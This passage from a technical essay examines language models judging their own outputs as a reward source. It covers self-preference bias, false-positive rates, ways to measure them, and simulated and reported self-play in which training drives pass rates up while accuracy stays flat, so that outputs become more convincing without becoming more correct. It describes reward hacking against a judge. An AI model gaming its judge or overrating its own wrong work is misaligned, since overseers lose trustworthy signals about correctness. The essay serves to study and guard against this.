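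*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a link of this kind for questions about medical images. All six models tested accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was, which model wrote each answer, and the dataset. This would happen if the gaps in knowledge that led a model to a wrong answer also kept it from spotting the error, but it would also happen if models favoured their own answers.

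Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models stated the engineering constraints correctly in their plans, broke them in the code, and then overstated how well the code complied. A judge that reads a tool's comments and schema could similarly take a correct description of what the code should do as evidence that the code does it. Commit-first judging, in which the judge writes its own answer before it uses the one it is judging, may help, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

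Reading a tool's code can also miss errors that running it would reveal. For example, a tool for decoding Caesar ciphers might shift each letter forward instead of back. Its code differs from a correct tool's by one sign and looks just as plausible. Running it on one message with a known solution exposes the error, unless the shift is 13, where both directions give the same letter. SMITH's judge has instructions not to execute code in its head, so it would have difficulty catching a wrong sign.

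That instruction may be too cautious for models with the right training. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes models that were trained to predict a program's output and then used their predictions to choose and repair solutions to competitive programming problems. The predictions were relatively close to real execution. Simulation could therefore be useful for code that needs a lot of compute or is dangerous to run. SMITH already runs its tools in a sandbox, so simulation would only add a source of error.

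### Is judging easier than producing?

The case for self-judging depends on the claim that judging an output is easier than producing it, known as the generator-verifier gap. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this directly in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*. They had three sizes of FLAN-T5, an older family of language models, write sentences using given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". Human evaluators decided which sentences were correct. Each model then answered yes or no to whether its own sentences had used all the words correctly.

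| Model | Correct sentences | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts from always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780M | 27% | 42% | 73% |
| 3B | 39% | 54% | 61% |
| 11B | 60% | 66% | 60% |

The percentages in the first two columns aren't comparable, so they don't support Pang and colleagues' conclusion that evaluation is easier. Random guessing would almost never produce a correct sentence, but it would get half of all yes-or-no verdicts right. The smallest model judged less accurately than random guessing, and only the largest did better than always giving the same answer. Even if the 780M model accepted every correct sentence, it must also have accepted about 79% of the wrong ones, because only 42% of its verdicts were right. So $t-f$ was at most 0.21 and may have been negative.

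Their training results are better evidence. They trained the 780M model on 12 reasoning tasks, using a frozen copy of it to decide whether each answer was correct. Average accuracy rose from 31.2% to 37.1%. Rewarding the model using the true answers instead raised it to 43.9%, so self-judging achieved a little under half of that gain. The frozen copy could probably tell better answers from worse ones to some extent, at least on some tasks. On Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no logic puzzles, true answers raised accuracy from 43.6% to 72.2%, but self-judging raised it only to 52.9%, about what guessing would achieve.

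Whether judging an answer is easier than producing one seems to depend mostly on the task. Lu and colleagues found that checking improved results more on Sudoku, a logic problem called 3SAT and two sets of mathematics problems than on questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge. Solving a Sudoku takes much longer than checking a finished grid, but someone who doesn't know enough chemistry to answer a question usually can't mark the answer either.

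A tool can be hard to check even when the task it performs is easy to check. A single Countdown answer is quick to check, but a Countdown tool has to work for any set of numbers, so a judge that only reads the code must work out whether its search could miss a solution. Running the tool and checking its answers makes evaluation easy again.

### From self-correction to reasoning models

The best-known evidence against self-judging is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), in which Huang, Chen and colleagues had several models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. When the researchers used the known answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, GPT-4's accuracy on the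 same mathematics rose to 97.5%. They concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

Pang and colleagues reasonably object that writing useful criticism can be as hard as solving the problem, whereas a reward requires only a verdict. The experiment measures revised answers, not verdicts, so it gives no true-positive or false-positive rate. Asking a model to look for problems may also lead it to change a correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo scored 84.0% on the commonsense questions before review and between 74.5% and 81.5% after one round, depending on the wording of the request. Anyone testing a judge should therefore use the exact prompt it will have in training.

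The models in that experiment are also three years old, and many newer ones check their work as they reason. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of outputs from DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues found that this habit made the newer models almost no better at judging themselves.

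The study covered 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. For the main comparison, 21 of these models judged their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Training for reasoning greatly improved Qwen3's ability to solve problems and made it less likely to reject its own correct answers, but it also made it more likely to accept its wrong ones.

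Lu and colleagues suggest that a model gains little from rechecking an answer it has already checked. This explanation is plausible, and it is discouraging for self-given rewards because the errors that reach the judge are ones the same model has already missed.

Part of the difference in gain, however, may arise because a strong model's own answers contain fewer errors to remove than answers from other families, which include those of much weaker models. A strong model's errors are probably also harder to spot, which could raise its false-positive rate on its own answers even if it would miss equally subtle errors by other models just as often. *Verification Mirage* still found an excess after adjusting for the model that wrote each answer, so this probably isn't the whole explanation, at least for medical images.

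Training can make a model a better judge, but training it to solve problems does not reliably do so. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics for 1,000 steps, either to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions. They then tested how accurately each version judged another model's solutions.

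| Model | Before training | After learning to solve | After learning to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems hardly changed the smallest model's judging and made the 3B model's worse. The 7B model's judging improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge, so the claim that solving doesn't teach judging may not hold for larger models. Learning to judge also improved solving. The 7B judge averaged 38.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.9% for the version trained to solve problems. But Chen and colleagues needed known answers to train the judges, so that a program could label each solution as correct or wrong. They also kept equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions in each batch, so that a judge couldn't do well by always giving the same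 verdict.

### What to measure for tools, and on how many

These studies tested judgments of answers and programs, not of tools with schemas, and Tam and colleagues don't report their judge's error rates. So anyone who builds a similar loop has to measure the error rates of their own judge.

Each tool needs two labels: whether the code returns correct answers when a program calls it with the right arguments, and whether an evaluator that sees only the schema can get correct answers from the tool. If the code works but the evaluator can't get correct answers, the schema is probably at fault. Calculating $t$ and $f$ separately for each label makes sense, since a judge might be good at spotting vague schemas and bad at spotting wrong code.

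The 16 test questions that SMITH uses are enough for a graded reward but too few to certify a tool as correct. A tool that fails on 5% of inputs still has a 44% chance of answering all 16 correctly. With 100 questions, the chance drops to 0.6%, and a question generator can easily produce that many.

Code that runs and prints plausible output may still be faulty. In *More with Less* (2026), an automated system translated scientific programs and checked the translations by compiling them, running them and inspecting their output. A separate language model then reviewed the 999 translations that had produced output and rejected 117 that had passed the first check. The most common faults were placeholder code, numerical errors and skipped verification steps. The second model may also have made mistakes, so a person should read a sample of the disagreements before trusting either check.

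The sample must also contain enough correct tools and enough wrong ones. *When Verification Fails* (2026) tested self-verification with GPT-4o-mini because that model got some of the problems right and some wrong. A model that always succeeds gives no information about $f$, and one that always fails gives none about $t$. The paper also checked whether a rejection identified the actual error. This check is worth copying because a judge that rejects a wrong tool for an imaginary fault may reject correct tools for the same reason.

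A sample of about 500 tools is a reasonable starting point. With 13 task types, as in SMITH, five prompts per type and eight attempts per prompt, the policy writes 520 tools. If a fifth of them are correct, that gives about 104 correct tools and 416 wrong ones. The 95% margin of error for a rate $r$ measured on $n$ tools is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

For the example judge, this gives margins of ±6 points for $t = 0.9$ and ±5 points for $f = 0.6$. The real margins are wider, because attempts at the same prompt tend to share mistakes. If the verdicts on wrong tools from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 416 wrong tools carry about as much information as 160 independent ones, and the margin for $f$ grows to about 8 points. The margin for $t-f$ is then about 10 points, which is small enough to distinguish a weak judge with a difference of 0.3 from a useless one.

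The same sample also gives the AUC within prompts. This measures how often the judge ranks correct tools above wrong ones for the same prompt, so only groups that contain both can be used. If attempts succeeded independently, about 54 of the 65 groups would contain both, but the real number will be lower.

If a person has to label the tools, labeling 100 correct and 100 wrong ones gives a margin of error of about 11 points on $t-f$, before allowing for shared mistakes. With 20 of each, the margin is 25 points, which is too wide to be very useful. A policy that succeeds 2% of the time would have to write about 5,000 tools to produce 100 correct ones, so starting with easier tasks is better. If the margin of error around $t-f$ includes zero, the judge shouldn't supply any of the reward.

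An average false-positive rate can hide a common fault that the judge accepts every time. Someone should read the incorrect tools that the judge accepted, sort them by fault, and write a fixed test for any fault that the judge nearly always accepts.

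## Measuring whether a judge favours its own work

A judge that accepts 60% of the policy's wrong tools may be just as lenient with wrong tools from any other model, or more lenient with the policy's. The two cases need different fixes. Switching to an unrelated judge of similar ability removes favouritism, but may do little if such judges can't read the code well enough to see the fault. Telling the cases apart requires a measure of self-preference, but the obvious measures count some effects of better work or ordinary judging mistakes as bias.

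### Subtracting merit

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues were among the first to raise the problem of self-preference, which they called self-enhancement bias, in their 2023 work on language models as graders. Most studies of it show the judge two answers to a question, its own and another model's, without saying who wrote which, and ask it to pick the better one. Judges also tend to favour an answer for its position, so researchers usually ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. The simplest measure is how often the judge picks its own answer, but a strong model should do so often because its answers are often better.

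Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore subtract the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is better, going by known answers or by the verdicts of unrelated models. Write $a$ for that share, $e$ for how often the judge picks its own answer when it is better (earned preference), and $u$ for how often it does so when its answer is worse (unearned self-preference). Then

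$$\text{bias} = \big[a\,e + (1-a)\,u\big] - a = \underbrace{(1-a)\,u}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{a\,(1-e)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

Suppose the judge's own answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. The judge picks it in 54 of those 60 pairs and in 16 of the other 40, so it picks its own answer 70 times when it should have done so 60 times. In the formula, $a$ is 0.6, $e$ is 0.9 and $u$ is 0.4, so the unearned credit is 0.16, the unrecognised merit is 0.06, and the bias is 0.10.

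The two kinds of error can cancel. If $e$ were 0.8 and $u$ were 0.3, both terms would be 0.12 and the bias would be zero, although the judge would be wrong about 24 pairs in 100. It is better to report $e$ and $u$ separately.

A worse problem is that subtracting merit doesn't separate favouritism from ordinary bad judging. A judge that tosses a coin picks its own answer half the time, so its bias is $0.5 - a$. If the model's answers are better in only 20% of pairs, that bias is +0.30, and if they are better in 70%, it is −0.20. Its unearned self-preference is 0.5 either way. None of these numbers is evidence of favouritism, because the judge chooses at random.

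### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favour their own work because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people.

The researchers had no ratings of which summary was better, so they compared the models' judgments of the same pairs. If GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 agrees, GPT-3.5 will prefer its own 30% of the time, and the two figures will add up to 100%. The actual figures added up to more, which the researchers took as evidence of self-preference. But a judge that is close to guessing can produce the same result. If GPT-4 rightly prefers its own summaries to Llama 2's 70% of the time and Llama 2 guesses, choosing its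 own 50% of the time, the figures add up to 120%. Llama 2 was close to guessing, because it reversed 89% of its choices when the order of the two summaries changed, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

In the recognition experiments, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. Across the fine-tuned versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the summary with more vowels, followed the same trend, so the researchers concluded that fine-tuning itself had not caused the pattern. Fine-tuning also had not improved the models' summaries, since judges preferred them to the originals only 46% of the time.

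Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. An alternative is that a model fine-tuned to pick its own summary out of two may keep picking it out of habit when asked which is better. The vowel-counting versions don't rule this out, because they were never trained to pick their own work.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) offered a different explanation, familiarity, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared the answers of two models, and measured how often each of eight models agreed with those people on pairs that included its own answer. GPT-4 agreed in 94.5% of the pairs where people preferred its answer and in 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other one. They measured bias as the difference between these two rates, which was 0.520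 for GPT-4, the largest of the eight. Three weaker models had negative values.

Subtraction gives a much smaller number from the same counts. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs and the other answer in 278, so they chose GPT-4 87.6% of the time. GPT-4 chose itself 89.9% of the time, a bias of 2.3 points. The bias is this small, despite an unearned self-preference of 58%, because GPT-4's answer was seldom the worse one. The 2.3 points may be what matters for a leaderboard, but the 58% matters more in training, because a policy that is just starting to write tools will often be wrong.

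Wataoka and colleagues tested familiarity using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model's own predictions and tends to be low for text the model wrote. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of the six, who had written an answer also made little difference once perplexity was similar. This suggests the judges favour text that resembles their own, whoever wrote it.

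The familiarity explanation has gaps. The researchers couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest bias. OASST-Pythia-12B was among the models that strongly favoured familiar text, yet it underrated its own answers overall, so some other factor must have outweighed that preference.

### Strong models and their rare mistakes

Chat and summarisation tasks have no agreed right answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that do: mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters each judged their own answers against those of the same seven models, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

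Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.90 on the three benchmarks. They also picked their own answers more often, but mostly when those answers were correct, which Chen and colleagues call legitimate self-preference. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on MATH500, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time.

When its own answer was wrong, however, the same model still picked it 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible when a model is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 pairs and it picks all 96. In the other 4, it picks its own wrong answer 86% of the time, or about 3.4 times. It therefore picks its own answer 99.4 times, and 96 of those picks, or 97%, are right. On mathematics and knowledge questions, the stronger models had fewer wrong answers but were generally more inclined to pick them. The pattern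 was weaker for code.

Chen and colleagues call it harmful self-preference when a judge picks its own wrong answers. A high rate of this may not show bias, because the judge got these questions wrong itself and may be guessing about every model's answers to them.

### Comparing with another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues' main contribution is a control for this, which they call the evaluator quality baseline. They take a question the judge got wrong and a better reference answer, and record the probability the judge gives to its own answer being the better of the two. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the reference answer, and ask again.

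For example, a policy might write a bit-counting tool that checks only the lowest 16 bits. A copy of the policy, acting as judge, might give this tool a 45% chance of being better than a correct one, and give another model's faulty bit counter a 40% chance against the same correct tool. The judge does badly in both cases, and only 5 of the 45 percentage points depend on which model wrote the tool.

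If $s(x, y)$ is the probability the judge gives to answer $x$ over answer $y$, the measure is

$$\text{excess} = \text{mean}\big[\,s(\text{own wrong}, \text{reference}) - s(\text{another's wrong}, \text{reference})\,\big]$$

When several other models got the same question wrong, the second term is the average over those models. A paired test then checks whether the excess is reliably above zero. A judge that decides by coin toss scores zero.

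Roytburg and colleagues used this control to rerun the experiments of four earlier papers, including Chen's and Panickssery's, on nine datasets and 16 models. QuALITY contains multiple-choice questions about long passages, and AlpacaEval contains open-ended instructions. The third column of figures below is the excess, and the second is calculated as the difference between the other two.

| Judge and benchmark | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Excess | Cases |
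|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 | 2,259 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MBPP+ | 22.9% | 22.9% | 0.0 | 104 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |

On QuALITY, Qwen2.5-7B gives 30% of its vote to its own wrong answers but even more to other models' wrong answers, so the 30% is not evidence of self-preference. On AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B favours its own inferior answer about twice as strongly as another model's, but it shows no such preference on code. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on both the judge and the task, so measuring it on chat answers doesn't establish how the judge treats tools.

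Of these benchmarks, the Python programs of MBPP+ are the closest to tools. Seven of the 11 judges kept a statistically significant excess there, of at most 10.3 points. The largest Qwen and Llama models, which looked most biased in Chen and colleagues' results, still have an excess on most tasks.

Roytburg and colleagues describe their two headline figures inconsistently. According to the abstract, 51% of examples in earlier findings remain significant and cover 89.6% of self-preference, which suggests that most of it survived. According to the introduction, 89.6% is the part that the judges' uncertainty accounts for, and the detailed results support this. The 51% refers to combinations of judge and dataset, not examples, because 28 of the 54 combinations listed (52%) keep a significant excess. The 89.6% is the average relative fall from the first column of figures in the table above to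 the third, over the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. The paper's conclusion also puts the remainder at 10.4%.

On average, judges gave other models' wrong answers about 90% as much of their vote as they gave their own. That average includes cases such as Qwen2.5-7B on QuALITY, where the fall is more than 100% and offsets real self-preference elsewhere. Among the 28 combinations with a significant excess, the fall averages 75%, so about a quarter of the original figure remains. With 54 tests at the 5% level, two or three of the 28 could be flukes.

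The control works well only if the two wrong answers are about equally hard to spot. If a strong judge's errors are harder to spot than those of the models that stand in for it, some excess will remain even without favouritism. Qwen2.5-72B's average excess on mathematics, knowledge and code fell from about 13 points to 8 when Roytburg and colleagues used either only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge or only the two models closest to it in accuracy. Results for several other judges moved by similar amounts, and some changed sign, so the figure for any one judge is rough.

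A popular remedy is to have the judge reason at length before choosing. Chen and colleagues reported that judges picked fewer of their own wrong answers when they did this, but the effect is inconsistent once the control's baseline is applied. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's excess over the baseline from 10.3 points to −4.8 on MMLU but raised it from 9.4 to 18.9 on MATH500.

### Newer models, code and checklists

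Those judges are mostly small or old by 2026 standards. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a format closer to the one a tool judge would use. The judge sees one output and answers yes or no to each item on a checklist, or rubric. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the items were hidden unit tests. The judge had to say whether a program would pass each test, and running the program gave the true answer.

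Their measure is a ratio of false-positive rates. It divides the share of failed tests that a judge wrongly marks as passed in its own programs by the average share for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 1 for two of the three Gemma models.

The ratio makes accurate judges look bad because they make so few errors on unrelated models' programs. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, yet it was the best judge in the study and judged 97% of all tests correctly. It can't wrongly pass more than 100% of the failures in its own programs, so it must have passed at most 5% of those in unrelated models' programs. The smallest Gemma model had a ratio of only 1.5 but judged 46% of tests correctly.

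Pombal and colleagues tried to rule out that GPT-5's own bugs are simply harder to spot by keeping only the tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. The ratio was still 5.5 compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 compared with Qwen3-235B. These ratios are less reliable than they look. The comparison with Claude rests on 209 tests, and the benchmark has about 32 tests per problem, so the failures may come from a handful of problems. The error margins also treat every test as independent, although a judge that misreads one program will probably get many of its tests wrong.

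Even a reliably measured ratio wouldn't prove favouritism. As with the leap-year tool, GPT-5 may repeat its own misreading when it acts as judge, yet still reject another model's program that fails the same test for a different reason. For someone building a reward, the policy's bugs get through either way, but the explanation affects the choice of remedy, because hiding who wrote the program can't correct a misreading.

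When the checklist items were simple instructions, such as using no commas, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio reliably above 1. More reasoning made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more accurate on these items but did not reduce self-preference. Pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than checklists or direct scores on the same outputs. This is one reason to have a judge score each tool separately.

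Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written which. Self-preference is the average rank the other seven models gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and the one that wrote it ranks it second, the self-preference is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. In simulated conversations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

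Holding the answer fixed prevents a model's good answers from being mistaken for favouritism. But the standard is other models' opinions, not doctors'. A model that disagrees with the others about the best drug will rank its own recommendation highly, and would do the same if another model had made that recommendation. The 1.22 places therefore combine favouritism with a model's tendency to agree with itself. Only that tendency would affect a judge that doesn't know who wrote each answer and doesn't prefer its own style.

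Judges that read images show the pattern too. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every model tested had a positive self-preference score, and Qwen-based models tended to favour one another. Giving the judge a reference answer changed the size of the bias in most cases.

### Does recognising its own work make a judge favour it?

The cleanest way to test whether authorship matters is to change only who the judge thinks produced the work. Chae, Kim and colleagues did this with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). To remove writing style as a factor, they had each model choose 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story elements. The judges then scored the selections out of 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

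Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher. Most of this difference reflected the quality of the selections, because judges in general gave high scores to the same models' selections. Chae and colleagues excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Among the remaining eight, they found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored.

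They then told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, and whether the label was true made no detectable difference. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, labelling work as the judge's own raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility.

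Panickssery and colleagues had run a similar test with summaries. When they swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labelled as their own, but on only one of the two sets of articles. Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

So a belief about authorship can change a score, but it is much less certain that judges form such a belief when nobody tells them who wrote the work. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each program. The models' self-preference ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This fits well with the idea that judges favour work they recognise as their own, but it would also fit a judge that says it wrote the programs it likes. The ratio was still 1.48 among the programs with the lowest perplexity, so familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference for code.

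Roytburg and colleagues' control gives the strongest reason to doubt the recognition account. On the news summaries that first suggested that account, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries a share of their vote that was 18 to 23 points lower than the share they gave other models' inferior summaries. Some of that gap may reflect quality, because the other models included much newer ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, which may write better summaries. But the gap is hard to explain if models generally recognise and favour their own work.

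The recognition account is therefore plausible for some judges but unproven as a general explanation. The label experiments still support a simple precaution, which is keeping authorship out of the judge's prompt. Asking a judge to "review the function you wrote" can shift its scores, so "review this function" is safer. Real model names may have other effects. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places.

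### Measuring self-preference for tools

None of these studies had a judge score a tool together with its schema, so a builder has to run the comparison. The sample of 520 tools from the previous section includes 416 wrong tools written by the policy. A second model of similar ability can attempt the same prompts until it has produced about as many wrong tools. The judge then scores both sets of wrong tools using its training prompt, without authorship labels. If it accepts 60% of the policy's wrong tools and 50% of the other model's, the difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. That margin doesn't account for mistakes shared between attempts at the same prompt. Detecting a difference of 3 or 4 points would require a much larger sample.

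The two models will make different mistakes, and one model's may be harder to spot. An engineer can control for this by planting the same fault in correct tools from both models, for example by reversing the direction of the shift in two Caesar decoders. Neither model made the planted fault, so if the judge misses it more often in the policy's code, the likelier cause is that the judge is responding to a familiar style or recognising the code as its own. If the judge misses more faults in the policy's code only when the models made the mistakes themselves, the likelier cause is that it shares the policy's gaps in knowledge.

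How much an excess matters also depends on how the loop uses the scores. In GRPO, where every attempt in a group comes from the policy, an extra half point on every tool's score cancels out. The same half point does harm if tools must exceed a fixed score to be accepted, or if the policy's tools compete with another model's for places in a library. A preference for familiar text wouldn't cancel out within a group, because it would favour the policy's most typical attempts over its unusual ones.

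A judge with no self-preference can still be unsafe to use. A judge that accepts 60% of wrong tools, whoever wrote them, has no self-preference, while one that accepts 10% of the policy's wrong tools and 1% of everyone else's has a ratio of 10. If their true-positive rates are equal, the second is still a far better source of reward, because it accepts a sixth as many of the policy's wrong tools. Whether a judge is good enough should depend on its false-positive rate on the policy's own tools. The excess over its rate on other tools can then help to decide whether a judge from another family is worth trying.

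## What training does to a score the model gives itself

A judge's false-positive rate, measured before training, describes the wrong tools the policy writes at that point. Training changes which wrong tools the policy writes. When the judge's verdicts are the reward, each update makes the faults the judge misses more common. Using the judge once to sort a batch of finished tools doesn't change how common those faults are.

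An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose 20% of the policy's tools are correct, 70% have obvious faults, and 10% share one fault that the judge never notices. The judge accepts 90% of correct tools, 10% of obviously faulty ones, and all of those with the fault it misses. Its false-positive rate is 21%, which looks tolerable. Each round of training multiplies each kind of tool's share by one plus its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

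| Round | Correct | Obvious fault | Missed fault | Pass rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 35% | 21% |
| 5 | 53% | 12% | 34% | 84% | 77% |
| 10 | 54% | 1% | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 0% | 58% | 96% | 100% |
| 40 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 98% | 100% |

At first, accuracy more than doubles because training removes the obviously faulty tools. But the judge, which doesn't change during training, accepts every tool with the fault it misses and only nine in ten correct tools, so tools with that fault slowly replace the correct ones. By round 40, accuracy is back where it started, and the judge accepts almost every tool.

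The judge's average false-positive rate therefore matters less than how often it accepts correct work relative to whichever of the policy's possible mistakes it accepts most often. If this judge had accepted every correct tool, tools with the fault it missed would never have outnumbered correct ones, and accuracy would have settled at two thirds.

### Self-play with a hidden anchor

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect in self-play, where one model is both policy and judge. In each iteration, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The same model then read each answer with its question and working, but no reference answer, and scored it from 0 to 1, accepting it if the score was at least 0.5. Direct preference optimization trained the model on pairs of accepted and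 rejected answers to the same question, making the accepted one more likely. Zhou ran two iterations of up to 96 optimiser steps each, with three random seeds.

The hidden anchor checks whether the final answer exactly matches the dataset's answer on 1,319 questions outside the training set. It never appears in a prompt or affects the reward.

The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between them was already 51 points before any training, and self-play widened it by 23 points to about 74. Self-play also removed most of the judge's remaining usefulness. In one of the three runs, the true-positive rate stayed at about 96% while the false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. The difference between these two rates, which determines the strength of the useful signal, fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

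The policy and the judge share weights, so training could have raised the pass rate just by making the judge more lenient. Zhou tested this by having the original, untrained judge mark the answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had become harder to reject. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, but had arithmetic errors.

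Starting with a strict judge did not prevent it from accepting wrong answers later. The untrained Qwen3-8B accepted 44% of its own wrong answers, the lowest rate of the three model sizes Zhou tested this way. When the same untrained judge scored the wrong answers the model gave after self-play, it accepted 93%, the highest rate of the three.

### How large the gap can get

The judge-truth gap is the pass rate minus the share of outputs that are correct. With the pass-rate formula from the section on testing a judge, this is

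$$\text{gap} = p\,t + (1-p)\,f - p = (1-p)\,f - p\,(1-t)$$

The first term counts wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct outputs that it rejects. Since $f$ is at most 1 and the second term can't be negative,

$$\text{gap} \le 1 - p$$

A judge can accept at most 100% of the outputs, so it can overstate accuracy by at most the share that is wrong. The maximum overstatement is 80 percentage points for a policy that gets 20% of its tools right, and 5 points for one that gets 95% right.

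In this form, the bound follows from arithmetic and holds for any judge, so no experiment could falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments instead test whether self-play leaves accuracy roughly unchanged, so that the starting accuracy predicts the ceiling, and whether training drives the gap close to that ceiling.

| Setting | Starting accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after self-play |
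|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with chain of thought | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

In the first two settings, the gap comes within 6 points of the ceiling. With chain of thought, where the model reasons at length before answering, the gap is much smaller, mainly because the model makes fewer errors for the judge to accept. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge slightly understated accuracy.

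Zhou also proposes a risk score that a builder can calculate before training by multiplying the starting false-positive rate by the share of wrong outputs. It doesn't reliably rank settings by how much the model's score for itself will inflate. Qwen3-8B had a risk score of 0.30 and ended with a gap of 62 points, while Qwen3-14B had a higher risk score, 0.35, but a smaller gap, 53 points. The risk score describes the errors the policy makes before training, and the 8B model learned to make different ones.

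### The exact-match control and selection without training

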